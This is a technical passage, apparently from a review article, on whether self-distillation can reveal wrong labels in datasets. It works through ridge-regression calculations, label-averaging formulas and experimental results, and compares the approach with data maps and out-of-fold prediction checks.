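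The teacher misses half of the true weight and keeps half of the noise. The full imitator misses three quarters of the weight and keeps a quarter of the noise. After squaring,

teacher's error = 0.25 S + 0.25 N

full imitator's error = 0.5625 S + 0.0625 N

Imitation lowered the variance and raised the bias. The student has the smaller error when 0.1875 N > 0.3125 S, which means N must exceed about 1.67 S.

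For other values of ξ the student learns z × (1/2 − ξ/4). The value that minimises its error is

best ξ = 2(N − S) / (N + S)

which passes 1 when N exceeds 3S. The next table sets S to 1.

| Noise variance N | Teacher's error | Full imitator's error | Best ξ | Error at the best ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.594 | −0.67 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.688 | 0.67 | 0.667 |
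| 4 | 1.250 | 0.813 | 1.20 | 0.800 |

In the last row, even a student that fully imitates the teacher keeps too much of the noise, so the best student puts a negative weight on the given labels. Das and Sanghavi call this anti-learning. They proved that the best ξ rises with the noise variance for any number of directions, and they recommend trying values above 1 when many labels are wrong.

### The teacher's penalty matters as much as the noise

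At the best ξ, the student in this example learns the weight z × S/(S + N), which is exactly what a single ridge regression with λ = N/S would learn. So with one direction, self-distillation only corrects for a badly chosen penalty.

Self-distillation can do more when there are many directions, because the same penalty applies to all of them and a second round changes their relative sizes. With λ = 1, a direction with singular value 3 keeps 90% of its measured weight after one round and 81% after two, while a direction with singular value 0.5 keeps 20% and then 4%. This helps when the strongest directions also have the largest true weights, and Das and Sanghavi proved that in such cases the best student beats the best-tuned ridge regression. They also constructed cases in which it never does, at any noise level. *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation* (Pareek, Du and Oh,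 2024) showed that, compared with a single round, several rounds can cut the avoidable part of the error by a factor as large as the number of features.

The one-direction example also shows a problem with inferring label noise from the student's improvement. In the next table, the data stay fixed, with S = N = 1, and only the penalty changes.

| Penalty λ | Teacher learns | Full imitator learns | Teacher's error | Full imitator's error | Best ξ |
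|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 z | 0.98 z | 0.98 | 0.96 | 50 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 z | 0.64 z | 0.68 | 0.54 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 0.50 z | 0.25 z | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 z | 0.06 z | 0.63 | 0.88 | −1.3 |

The labels are equally noisy in every row, yet the full imitator does much better than its teacher in the second row and much worse in the last. *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression* (Dang, Patil and Rinaldo, 2026) proves, with almost no assumptions about the data, that the best ξ is positive if a larger penalty would have reduced the teacher's error, negative if a smaller one would have, and zero if the teacher's penalty was already the best. The paper also compares the best student with the best-tuned ridge regression on four real datasets, and the student did better on two.

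In the first row, the teacher nearly reproduces its training labels, so the student trains on almost the same labels again and gains almost nothing, although half of the variation in z is noise. In the limit λ = 0, teacher and student are identical.

### Averaging labels over similar examples

Ridge regression predicts numbers, but most annotation errors are wrong categories. Jeong and Chung (2025), in *Rethinking Self-Distillation*, studied classification with any number of classes. They used linear probing, in which only the last layer of the network learns and the earlier layers, already trained, stay fixed. They found that self-distillation averages the labels of similar examples, meaning those whose features (the outputs of the fixed layers) point in similar directions.

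A preprint of the same work, *Understanding Self-Distillation and Partial Label Learning in Multi-Class Classification with Label Noise* (2024), contains the formula for the simplest case. Any two examples of the same true class are equally similar, and any two of different classes are less similar. After t rounds of training, the model's prediction for an example is a mixture of three things:

prediction = aᵗ × its own given label + (bᵗ − aᵗ) × the average given label of its true class + (1 − bᵗ) × equal probability for every class

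The numbers a and b lie between 0 and 1, with a smaller than b, and they depend on the penalty, the size of the dataset and the similarities. Round 1 is the teacher, which trains on the given labels, and round 2 is the first student. Because a is smaller than b, the weight on an example's own label shrinks faster than the weight on its neighbours' labels.

Suppose a task has two classes, cat and dog, and a cluster of ten similar cat pictures includes two wrongly labelled "dog". A matching cluster of ten dog pictures includes two wrongly labelled "cat". Let a = 0.4 and b = 0.9.

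| Model | Probability of cat for the 8 pictures labelled "cat" | Probability of cat for the 2 pictures labelled "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher (round 1) | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| First student (round 2) | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Second student (round 3) | 0.73 | 0.67 |

The teacher still gives "dog" the highest probability for the two mislabelled pictures because their own labels have so much weight. In the student, the eight correct labels outweigh the two wrong ones, so it classifies both pictures correctly. The student is also less confident about the other eight pictures as a result.

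Now suppose that six of the ten cats have the label "dog".

| Model | Probability of cat for the 4 pictures labelled "cat" | Probability of cat for the 6 pictures labelled "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher (round 1) | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| First student (round 2) | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Second student (round 3) | 0.47 | 0.40 |

Here, by the third round, the averaging has also turned the four correct labels into "dog". The result depends on how the wrong labels are spread across classes, not just on how many there are. If there were ten classes and the six mistakes were spread over six of them, "cat" would still be the most common label in the cluster, with four votes against one for each of the six wrong classes. With the same a and b, the first student would then predict "cat" for all ten pictures. Jeong and Chung's condition for a perfect student is that, in every class, the share of correct labels must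 exceed the share of each particular wrong label by a margin that shrinks with each round.

Das and Sanghavi had found a similar pattern for two classes without using this formula. In one of their settings, when between 37.5% and 46.1% of the labels in each class are flipped, the teacher repeats every wrong label and the student corrects every one. With fewer flips the teacher already corrects the wrong labels itself, and with more the student fails too. Their proof assumes unlimited data and that all examples within a class are equally similar to each other.

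More rounds help only up to a point, because bᵗ also shrinks as t grows and every prediction drifts towards equal probabilities. In the example with two mislabelled pictures, the model would give "cat" a probability of 0.502 after 50 rounds. Jeong and Chung therefore tested a shortcut, in which the student trains on the teacher's two top classes, each with a probability of one half. This is useful when the teacher still ranks the wrong given label first but the true class second, as in the ten-class example. The two classes then have equal probability in the student's training target, and the neighbours' labels determine which one the student ranks first. In theory, one round is enough whenever the correct label is the most common one in its class, by any margin.

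The formula depends on two simplifications. The preprint uses a straight-line approximation of the function that turns a network's raw outputs into probabilities, and this is accurate when those outputs are small. It also assumes that examples with similar features share a true class. If a network's features do not separate sidewinders from horned vipers, the neighbours of a mislabelled snake may belong to the other species.

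### Hard labels and the size of the dataset

A soft label contains more information than a hard one because it includes the probabilities the teacher assigned to the other classes. Many researchers have credited this extra information, called dark knowledge, with the success of distillation. A simpler possible explanation is that label averaging gives the student training labels with fewer mistakes.

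Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata (2025) compared the two causes in *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model*. They studied a linear classifier on two overlapping clouds of points, one for each class, with a known share of flipped labels. Because the clouds overlap, no classifier can be perfect, unlike in most earlier analyses. They used the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that gives the exact error rate for very large datasets but is not a rigorous proof, and checked the result against simulations. The formulas take little compute to evaluate, so the group could compare a teacher and a student that each had the best possible settings. This meant that a badly chosen penalty could not explain the student's gain.

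When no labels were wrong, soft labels could help only through dark knowledge, and they lowered the error rate by less than 0.4 percentage points. The gains were larger when some labels were wrong, and hard predicted labels were enough to get most of them. Soft labels were clearly better than hard ones mainly where labels were cleaner or data scarcer, and the total gain there was small. Takanami and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from removing label noise.

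They also found that the gain depends on the size of the dataset relative to the number of features. The figures below are for clouds of equal size with 40% of the labels flipped.

- With fewer than about 0.2 examples per feature, even ten rounds hardly help, because the teacher is too poor to correct the labels.
- With more than about 10 examples per feature, three rounds bring the error close to that of a model trained on clean labels, but the teacher was already good and leaves little to gain.
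- In between, the teacher is good enough to correct many labels and still has a lot to gain from the corrections. The improvement is largest here.

A test on cat and dog photographs partly reproduced this pattern. In a label check, a dataset with 40% wrong labels can therefore show almost no improvement if it is very small or very large.

When the penalty is very strong and the data are few relative to the overlap of the clouds, repeating self-distillation indefinitely leads to an error rate of 50%, the same as guessing. Unequal class sizes cause another problem, because strong penalties shrink the weights but not the constant term that favours the larger class. The model may then assign nearly everything to that class, which would make correct labels of the rarer class look wrong in a search for errors.

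Das, Dhillon and colleagues (2024), in *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy*, proved that for two classes with a gap between them, retraining on hard predicted labels helps when nearly half of the labels are flipped and the number of examples falls within a certain range. The lower end of that range is roughly d/(1 − 2p)², where d is the number of features and p is the share of flipped labels. At p = 0.4, this is about 25 times as many examples as features, ignoring constants and logarithms. In one of their simulations, with well-separated classes, retraining raised test accuracy from 89% to 97.67%. With the same noise and number of examples but a smaller gap between the classes, it brought no improvement.

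### A signal for one item

The label-averaging formula gives a score for a single label. For the teacher, set t = 1 and look at the class that the annotator chose:

teacher's probability for the given label = a + (b − a) × (share of similar examples with the same given label) + (1 − b) / (number of classes)

If the classes are equally large and equally compact, only the middle term differs between items, so the probability is low when few similar examples have the same label. In the cluster with two mistakes, the wrong labels score 0.55 and the right ones 0.85.

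Both scores are above one half, so checking only for labels that contradict the teacher's top choice would find nothing. Ranking the examples by the probability of the given label, lowest first, puts the two mistakes at the top. The student's probabilities separate wrong labels from right ones more clearly, at 0.38 and 0.78, and its top choice contradicts the wrong labels. In the cluster with six mistakes, the wrong labels score 0.75 and the right ones 0.65, so a reviewer using the same ranking would start with the correct labels.

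The signal is therefore reliable only if the correct label is the most common one among similar items, and if the items that the model represents as similar are alike in ways that matter for the label.

The third assumption is that the teacher has not memorised its labels. As the penalty approaches zero, a, b and the teacher's probability for every given label all approach 1. With a = 0.98 and b = 0.995, the two wrong labels in the first cluster would score 0.986 and the eight right ones 0.995. The wrong labels still score lower, but ordinary differences between training runs could easily hide a gap of 0.009. Deep networks also memorise their labels when they train for long enough, as the MNIST network of Baygorrea and Gomes did. A student that copies such a teacher learns the wrong labels again.

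Stopping the teacher early or giving it a stronger penalty can keep the signal. Cartography's confidence also keeps it, because the average includes the epochs before memorisation. Out-of-fold predictions keep it too, because they come from a model that did not train on the item, so the item's own label has zero weight.

*Error-Bounded Correction of Noisy Labels* (2020) contains a theorem that makes the third assumption precise for two classes. Suppose annotators flip 20% of the labels in each class at random. A classifier that has learned exactly how often each label occurs for each kind of item gives a correct given label a probability of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.2. The theorem applies when the classifier's probabilities are close to these frequencies for every item. Few correct labels can then score below a cut-off, and the closer the classifier is, the fewer there are. The cut-off is

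(1 − difference between the two flip rates) / 2

which is 0.5 when the rates are equal and 0.4 when they are 30% and 10%. A teacher that gives every label a probability near 1 is far from the frequencies, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

The theorem also assumes that few items lie near the border between the classes, which excludes most ambiguous items. If careful annotators would split evenly between the two labels for a sentence, a good classifier gives each label a probability of about 0.5, and the score cannot show whether the original annotator made a mistake.

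Results from Das and colleagues show how well disagreement picks out random errors. In one test they randomly changed 23% of the CIFAR-10 training labels to protect privacy, and used clean data to decide when to stop training. The consensus set, which is their name for the items whose given label matches the teacher's hard label, held about 76% of the items, and 96% of its labels were right. It follows that about 84% of the labels outside the set were wrong, and that these made up about 87% of all the wrong labels.

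In a harder test, with 100 classes and 32% wrong labels, the teacher's predictions were slightly less accurate than the given labels (66.5% against 68.1%), so replacing every label with the prediction would have made the data worse. Agreement between the two was still informative, since 95% of the labels in the consensus set were right, compared with about a third of those outside it. All of these label errors were random, which is the case that suits label averaging best.

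### A signal for a whole dataset

The second signal is the student's gain:

gain = student's accuracy on held-out items − teacher's accuracy on the same items

A positive gain suggests that the teacher's predictions were better training labels than the given ones. In the ridge calculation, the advantage of full imitation grows with N when S and λ stay fixed, and Das and Sanghavi saw the same trend in image classifiers as they corrupted more labels. However, a user who reads the gain as a measure of label noise is assuming that everything else was equal.

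The teacher's penalty is the most serious of these other influences. If it is too small, the student can make gains that a better penalty would also have achieved. If it is too large, the student does worse than the teacher, which can hide heavy noise. A fair test therefore requires tuning the teacher first and comparing it with a student tuned in the same way, as Takanami and colleagues did. Any datasets being compared must also be similar in size and class separation. A gain of three points on one dataset and one point on another does not show that the first has more wrong labels.

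Systematic labelling errors weaken the signal further. If most similar examples share the same mistake, the student reproduces it, and the gain from self-distillation can be zero or negative when many labels are wrong.

In ridge regression, N includes everything in the label that the features cannot predict, not just annotation errors. If two patients with identical measurements have different outcomes, both records may be correct, but imitation still reduces the variance they cause, just as it does for a typing error. So a gain from imitation is evidence of unpredictable labels, some of which may be valid.

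The held-out labels have to be trustworthy as well. If annotators flipped a share p of the test labels at random in a two-class task, the measured gain is the true gain multiplied by 1 − 2p, so a gain of 5 points shrinks to 3 when 20% of the labels are wrong. If the test labels contain the same systematic mistakes as the training labels, a student that has corrected some of them scores lower as a result.

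A user cannot avoid this requirement by looking only at the models' outputs. In *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression*, Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026) studied students that learn from a teacher's predictions on new, unlabelled items. They proved for ridge regression that the teacher's outputs and the unlabelled items do not determine how best to combine teacher and student. A small, independent set of labelled items is enough to estimate the best combination without training another model.

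## Experiments on self-distillation as a sign of label quality

Most experiments on self-distillation with wrong labels start from a dataset with fairly reliable labels. Researchers replace a known share of the training labels with wrong ones, train a teacher and a student, and test both on items that keep their original labels. Because they know the error rate, they can see whether the student's gain over the teacher rises with it. A user with a real dataset doesn't know the error rate and must infer it from the gain.

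### Gains on datasets with corrupted labels

Das and Sanghavi ran the broadest test. They took image networks already trained on ImageNet and trained only a new last layer for each dataset. The teacher learned from the given labels and the student only from the teacher's soft labels (ξ = 1).

The experiments used three kinds of label corruption. Random corruption can change a label to any other class. Hierarchical corruption changes it only to one of four similar classes, so a trout may become a "shark" but never a "mouse". Adversarial corruption changes it to one of the five classes that were hardest for a teacher trained on the original labels to distinguish from the true one. The table gives the student's gain in percentage points, averaged over three runs, for a ResNet-34 network. CIFAR-100 and Caltech-256 contain pictures of objects and animals in 100 and 257 classes, and Food-101 contains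 pictures of 101 dishes.

| Dataset and type of corruption | No labels corrupted | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256, random | −0.04 | 2.51 | 6.14 | 8.54 |
| Caltech-256, adversarial | −0.04 | 2.32 | 5.08 | 5.77 |
| CIFAR-100, random | −0.23 | 0.63 | 1.34 | 2.11 |
| CIFAR-100, hierarchical | −0.23 | 1.19 | 2.80 | 4.19 |
| Food-101, random | −0.37 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 1.12 |
| Food-101, adversarial | −0.37 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 1.85 |

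In every row, the student gains nothing on the original labels and gains more as corruption rises, as the theory predicts. But the size of the gain differs a lot between rows. The student gains 2.5 points with 10% wrong labels on Caltech-256, but less than that on CIFAR-100 even with 50% random corruption. To convert a gain into an error rate, a user would need a curve of gain against corruption for the same dataset, which requires a clean copy of the data.

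Hierarchical corruption, which swaps labels between similar classes, produced larger gains than random corruption on two of the three datasets. This is surprising if patterned errors weaken the signal. However, the patterns were mild, because at 50% corruption each of the four wrong classes receives only 12.5% of the items and the correct label is still by far the most common. Hierarchical corruption also did more harm to the CIFAR-100 teacher (50.8% accuracy, against 62.5% with random corruption), which left the student more to regain. None of these runs covers the harder case in which annotators keep mistaking one class for one particular other class.

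Das and Sanghavi also varied the imitation parameter. The best value they tried was above 1 in all eight of these settings.

| Corruption | Network | Gain at ξ = 1 | Best ξ | Gain at best ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256, 50% random | ResNet-34 | 8.54 | 1.5 | 10.04 |
| Caltech-256, 50% random | VGG-16 | 2.01 | 3.5 | 5.86 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% hierarchical | ResNet-34 | 4.19 | 1.2 or 1.5 | 4.46 |
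| CIFAR-100, 50% hierarchical | VGG-16 | 5.29 | 1.7 | 7.23 |
| Food-101, 50% adversarial | ResNet-34 | 1.85 | 1.2 | 1.87 |
| Food-101, 50% adversarial | VGG-16 | 3.85 | 1.5 | 4.39 |
| Stanford Cars, 30% random | ResNet-34 | 3.32 | 1.2 | 3.53 |
| Flowers-102, 30% adversarial | ResNet-34 | 0.54 | 5.0 | 3.21 |

The advantage on Food-101 with ResNet-34 is negligible, but several others are large. Dang and colleagues prove a matching theorem for two classes, in their work on students trained only on predictions. When the flip rate is close to 50%, full imitation corrects none of the wrong labels, while a suitable ξ still corrects them all.

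The best ξ is no better than the gain as a measure of noise. It was 1.2 for one dataset with 50% wrong labels and 5.0 for another with 30%. The gain also depends on the network. With the same corrupted Caltech-256 labels, it was 8.5 points for one network and 2.0 for the other. On Flowers-102 with 30% of the labels wrong, a user who tried only full imitation would have seen a gain of half a point.

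### Other causes of a gain

The experiments confirm the theory's caveat about the teacher's penalty, called weight decay in neural networks. Das and Sanghavi repeated the hierarchical CIFAR-100 test with twice the weight decay. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

| Labels corrupted | Teacher, weight decay 0.0005 | Its student | Teacher, weight decay 0.001 | Its student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
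| 0% | 72.77 | 72.54 | 72.99 | 72.26 |
| 10% | 69.39 | 70.58 | 70.59 | 70.62 |
| 30% | 62.18 | 64.98 | 64.64 | 66.41 |
| 50% | 50.80 | 54.99 | 54.71 | 58.53 |

Doubling the weight decay improved the teacher almost as much as self-distillation had. With 10% of the labels wrong, self-distillation added 1.2 points at the lower weight decay and nothing at the higher one, so at the higher setting it gave no sign of an error rate that is common in real datasets. With 50% wrong, the second student still gained 3.8 points, but an even higher weight decay might have reduced that gain too.

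The largest gain in the paper came from distilling a badly tuned teacher. On Caltech-256 with 50% random corruption and a weight decay of 0.0001, the best student beat its teacher by 13 points, 52.9% to 39.8%. A teacher with a weight decay of 0.0005 reached 57.6% without distillation.

Takanami and colleagues removed this problem by tuning the teacher and the student separately. They used the cat and dog pictures from CIFAR-10, flipped 40% of the training labels, and again trained only the last layer. The student gained about 5% at medium training-set sizes and almost nothing at large ones. With no flipped labels, they found no meaningful gain at any realistic setting. Hard labels brought much of the improvement, and a stronger base network (ResNet-50) left less room for improvement. This is the best evidence that self-distillation removes label noise even when the teacher's penalty is well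 chosen. But they tuned the settings on correctly labelled test pictures, which someone checking a doubtful dataset may not have.

All the experiments so far trained only the last layer. Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023) trained whole networks in *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, and the student often gained on the original labels too. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-56 gained 2.0 points with one group of training settings and 0.8 with another. With 20% of the labels flipped, it gained 2.9. A user who saw a 2-point gain could not tell whether wrong labels or the training settings caused it.

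Their explanation is that gradient descent fits the strongest patterns in the data first, and that self-distillation exaggerates this preference. This filters out wrong labels, but it can also help when the labels are right. Some of the original CIFAR-100 labels are probably wrong, so part of the 2.0 gain may come from real errors. Label errors cannot explain why changing the settings cut the gain by more than half.

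The gain from self-distillation can also understate label noise. Nagarajan and colleagues trained one CIFAR-100 teacher until it fitted every training label and another that fitted only half of the dataset. Self-distillation helped with the first teacher and hurt with the second. On ImageNet, their ResNet-18 teacher got just 78% of its training labels right, and teacher and student both scored 69.35% on the test images. Volkov and colleagues found that 12% of the ImageNet validation labels were wrong. If the training labels are anywhere near as noisy, a gain of zero is weak evidence of clean labels. But the ImageNet student was trained with a weight of only 0.1 on the teacher's predictions, so this was not a strong test.

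The teacher in the 20% experiment had fitted 99.9% of its training labels, including the flipped ones, yet its student still gained, which seems to contradict the theory. A likely reason is that Nagarajan and colleagues used a temperature of 4, meaning they divided the logits by 4 before computing the soft labels, which flattens the probabilities. Suppose that in a two-class task the given label's logit leads by 6 for a correctly labelled item and by 4 for a wrongly labelled one. The probabilities are 0.998 and 0.982, which are hard to tell apart. After the division they are 0.82 and 0.73. A teacher that has memorised its labels can therefore still pass on information about which ones fit badly, as long as training has not erased the difference between the logits.

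### Small gains and chance

The gains in the first table varied little between runs, with standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.29 points, and most of the gains are much larger than this variation. The runs differ little partly because training a last layer with a penalty has a single best solution, which every run approaches.

Jeong and Chung, who also trained only the last layer, saw larger spreads in accuracy, from 0.1 to 0.9 points. When they replaced between 70% and 85% of the CIFAR-100 labels, the first student gained 1.7 to 3.0 points, mostly more than the spread. Two further rounds changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +0.7 points, about the size of the spread. Their shortcut, training on the teacher's top two classes, beat the teacher by around 7 points at 85% noise but did slightly worse than the ordinary student at 70%.

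Repeating the training does not capture the uncertainty from the choice of test items, because every run uses the same ones. Suppose a test set has 1,000 items, and on 60 of them exactly one of the two models is right. Even if the models were equally good, the difference in their scores would typically vary by about √60 ≈ 8 items, or 0.8 percentage points, from one test set to another. With 10,000 items, 600 of them of this kind, it would vary by about 0.25 points.

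This matters most for language tasks, where the gains are small. In *Knowledge Distillation with Noisy Labels for Natural Language Understanding*, Bhardwaj, Ghaddar and colleagues (2021) randomly changed 25% or 50% of the labels in seven tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of English-language tests. They trained a small language model on the given labels for a few epochs, then continued training the same model, rather than a new student, on both the given labels and the predictions of its own best checkpoint. They describe the average gains as 0.5 points at 25% noise and 1.5 at 50%, but the averages in their results table rise by 0.9 (from 71.6 to 72.5) and 1.4 (from 54.7 to 56.1).

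At 25% noise, the score on CoLA, a grammaticality task, rose by 4.4 points, about 70% of the total gain, while scores on three of the seven tasks fell slightly. The scores on QQP, which tests whether two questions mean the same thing, are identical at both noise levels, which looks like a copying error. At 50% noise all seven scores rose, but six of the tasks have only two classes, and randomly flipping half of the labels in a two-class task leaves them with no information. On two of these tasks the models scored between 55% and 58%, little better than guessing. The score on MultiNLI, which has three classes, rose by only one point.

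Bhardwaj and colleagues averaged over three seeds without giving the spread, and they did not run self-distillation on the uncorrupted labels. Nagarajan and colleagues ran it on uncorrupted labels with the small and medium versions of RoBERTa on four text tasks, and found changes between −1.0 and +0.6 points. An average gain of 0.9 points with a quarter of the labels wrong is barely outside that range. For text classifiers like these, the gain is too small to show whether a dataset has many wrong labels.

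### Picking out single wrong labels

Evidence for the second signal, the one for single items, comes partly from the same experiment with 20% flipped labels. For each training picture, Nagarajan and colleagues compared the probabilities that the teacher and the student gave to the teacher's top class. The teacher had fitted nearly all of its labels, so this class was almost always the given label. For the flipped pictures, the teacher gave it a low probability and the student gave it an even lower one. Among the quarter of the pictures with the lowest teacher probabilities, a difference of 1 between two pictures in the teacher's log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), corresponded to a difference of about 1.55 in the student's, compared with about 1.26 without flipped labels. This agrees with the label-averaging formula, in which the student separates wrong labels from right ones more clearly than the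 teacher does.

Some correctly labelled pictures also had low probabilities, so ranking by probability would mix them with the errors. The researchers also found that the student corrects some of its teacher's mistakes and makes new ones. They suspect that the new mistakes are on items that resemble several classes. If so, a disagreement between teacher and student may equally mean that the item is ambiguous or that its label is wrong.

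A student can also be more accurate than the labels it trains on before it has finished learning them. Zhao (2023), in *Student as an Inherent Denoiser of Noisy Teacher*, studied parse trees, which divide a sentence into nested phrases. In most of the tests, a large language model, Codex, parsed the training sentences after seeing 35 to 50 examples, and a much smaller model, T5, learned from its output. Partway through training, T5's trees for some of the training sentences were closer to the human trees than Codex's were.

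Zhao then sorted the sentences by how well the student's tree matched the Codex tree. Codex trees tended to be better where the match was closer, because the student had learned the cleaner labels sooner. At the bottom of the ranking, both trees were sometimes poor, which suggests rare kinds of sentence on which both models were unreliable. Low agreement there shows that an item is hard, but is weaker evidence of which tree is wrong.

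After two epochs, Zhao kept the half of the labels with the highest agreement and trained a new student on that half alone. This raised F1, which measures overlap with the human trees from 0 to 100, from 77.2 to 78.1 on the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed English, and from 65.6 to 68.2 on CRAFT, which contains biomedical articles. In a self-distillation version, T5 learned from its own trees. Its F1 was 79.2 with all of them, 78.9 with the half it gave the highest probabilities, and 81.0 with the half that had the highest early agreement, so early agreement was a better filter than the model's certainty. The first model's trees serve as the given labels in Zhao's set-up, so the useful signal is a prediction from early in training, much like the predictions used to build a data map.

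In the retraining test by Das and colleagues, 96% of the labels that matched the teacher's prediction were right. This is also evidence for the item signal, though only for random errors.

Two studies from November 2026 found problems with this signal in language models that solve problems step by step. In this field the teacher is often the same model with extra information in its input, such as a worked solution, and the student learns to do without it. *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026) compared correct and incorrect solutions on 500 training problems. The teacher disagreed with the student equally strongly with either kind of solution, so the size of the disagreement did not show which solutions were wrong. The direction of the disagreement differed mainly towards the end of an answer, where the wrong solution had its errors. Most of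 the student's training was therefore the same with either solution, which makes the method tolerant of wrong solutions but poor at detecting them.

The other study, *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (2026), concerns labels that a model makes by voting. The model Qwen3-4B attempted 29,434 problems eight times each, and its most common answer became the label if at least half of the attempts agreed on it. That answer was right 87% of the time. On the 9,218 problems where at most six of the eight attempts agreed, more than a quarter had no usable majority, and the majority answer was right only 69% of the time. These figures imply that it was right about 93% of the time on the other problems. When a given answer contradicts the model's majority answer on a hard problem, the model is often wrong.

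Very few studies seem to rank suspected label errors by combining the teacher's prediction, the student's prediction and the given label, and then count how many of the top-ranked examples are true errors. The closest study from 2025 is probably *Knowledge Distillation with Adapted Weight*, which weights each training example by its estimated influence on the student. When 10% of the labels were flipped at random, the flipped examples received lower weights in both CIFAR-100 and SST-2, a set of sentences labelled as positive or negative. The teacher and student had different architectures, so this was ordinary distillation, and the weights were meant to improve training rather than to guide a reviewer.

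The best-tested substitute is disagreement between the given label and an out-of-fold prediction, which Northcutt and colleagues used in their 2021 audit to find labels that might be wrong. For example, the user can split a dataset into five parts and train five times, each time leaving out one part and then predicting its labels.

### What each check costs

The two methods differ most in how much extra training they need. The table counts the work beyond one ordinary training run.

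| Check | Extra training | What the user stores | Trusted labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data map | none, but one round of predictions after each epoch | one probability per item and epoch | none |
| Self-distillation, single items | one run | the teacher's class probabilities for each item | none |
| Self-distillation, whole dataset | one run, plus tuning and repeated seeds | the same, and the accuracy of each model | a held-out set |
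| Out-of-fold predictions, five parts | five runs on 80% of the data, or four full runs' worth | one set of class probabilities per item | none |

For SNLI's 549,000 examples and six epochs, the record needed for a data map is about 3.3 million numbers, or only 13 megabytes. Running predictions after each epoch takes perhaps a third as long as training, because it doesn't compute weight updates. Saving the probabilities during training avoids this extra time, but the examples are then scored by slightly different versions of the model.

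Most projects have time for one extra run. Nagarajan and colleagues report run times of a couple of hours for a CIFAR network, 6 to 8 hours for ImageNet and about 12 for a RoBERTa language model. Takanami and colleagues, who trained only a last layer, needed about two hours on a machine without graphics processors. The whole-dataset signal takes much more compute, because the gain means little until the user has tuned both models. Testing four weight decays for the teacher and four for the student, with three seeds each, takes 24 runs, or about 288 hours with the RoBERTa model.

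It also needs a held-out set with trusted labels, which could be used to measure label quality more directly. If experts carefully relabel 1,000 random items from the dataset and find that 10% of the given labels are wrong, the standard error of that estimate is about one percentage point. If the same 1,000 items are used to measure a student's gain, the gain is uncertain by nearly a point, and the user would still have to guess what error rate it corresponds to.

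## Finding errors in flipped, corrected and re-annotated data

Relabelling a random sample shows roughly how many labels in a dataset are wrong, but it doesn't find the wrong labels outside the sample. Ranking all the examples by confidence is meant to find those. The easiest way to test the ranking is to flip some correct labels and check whether those examples end up at the bottom. Mistakes made by annotators are harder to find, and on some datasets no detector has done much better than chance.

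### Flipped labels

Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped 1% of the WinoGrande training labels, about 400, and trained RoBERTa-large again on the altered data. The flipped examples moved to lower confidence, and some also to higher variability. The researchers then trained a linear classifier to separate flipped examples from untouched ones, using nothing but each example's confidence. They trained and tested it on balanced sets, half flipped and half untouched. It made no mistakes, so its F1 was 100%. F1 combines precision and recall in one number:

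F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A second classifier, which used only variability, scored an F1 of 70%. Flagging every example in a balanced set gives 50% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 67%, so the 70% is weak evidence that variability helps.

The perfect score is due in large part to the choice of examples. The researchers flipped only easy-to-learn ones, because flipping a label that was already wrong would have corrected it. A WinoGrande sentence has two possible answers whose probabilities add up to 1, so if the model's prediction stays the same after the flip, its confidence in the label changes from m to 1 − m. An easy example with a confidence of 0.97 drops to 0.03, where there are almost no correctly labelled examples. A harder one with a confidence of 0.60 drops only to 0.40, and a detector would have struggled with it because many correctly labelled examples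 have confidence that low.

Random flips are also unlike the mistakes that people make, which mostly confuse similar classes. In *Learning from Training Dynamics* (2023), Jia, Li and colleagues imitated these mistakes in CIFAR-100 by flipping labels only within its 20 groups of five similar classes. They describe this noise as harder to detect and closer to practice. Their detector is a small neural network that takes the probability of the given label at each epoch as input, and they trained it on labels they had flipped themselves. It beat area under the margin at every noise level in this test.

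The detector also worked on other image datasets without retraining, although some extra training on the new data clearly improved it. It tolerated up to about 20% errors in the supposedly clean labels it learned from. In the 200-epoch runs, the mislabelled pictures had a lower average probability and a higher variance than the correct ones. Mislabelled examples in a long run thus resemble example D in the data-map tables, which the model memorised late.

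### Checking flagged items by hand

Swayamdipta and colleagues next applied their confidence classifier to the original labels. It flagged only 31 of about 40,000 WinoGrande items, even though half of its training examples had been flipped, which could have made it flag far too many. In a similar experiment on SNLI, they flagged about 15,000 of 500,000 examples.

Two of the researchers then labelled 100 items from each dataset, half flagged and half not, without seeing the given labels or the classifier's output. They could mark an item as too ambiguous to label. After discussing their differences, they agreed on 96% of the items.

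| Dataset | Share of items flagged | Flagged items judged mislabelled or ambiguous | Unflagged items judged mislabelled or ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 0.08% | 67% | 13% |
| SNLI | 3% | 76% | 4% |

Flagged items were clearly worse than unflagged ones on both datasets. But with 50 items in each group, chance alone could shift the 67% and 76% figures by 12 or 13 points either way. For WinoGrande, the paper also describes a sample of 50 flagged items but reports only 31 in total. The results count mislabelled and ambiguous items together, so they do not show how many flagged labels were errors and how many were open to valid disagreement.

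If 13% of the unflagged WinoGrande items are mislabelled or ambiguous, the classifier missed about 5,200 such items and found about 20, a recall below 1%. For SNLI, the same calculation gives 11,400 found and 19,400 missed, a recall of about 37%. The SNLI estimate is based on two mislabelled or ambiguous items among 50 unflagged ones, so the true recall could be anywhere from about 15% to 80%.

The low recall on WinoGrande is probably due to the flip test. A classifier trained to recognise flipped easy examples learns to flag only labels to which the model assigns very low probability. Ranking all the items and reading down the list avoids this problem, because the reviewer decides where to stop.

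### Nine datasets with known errors

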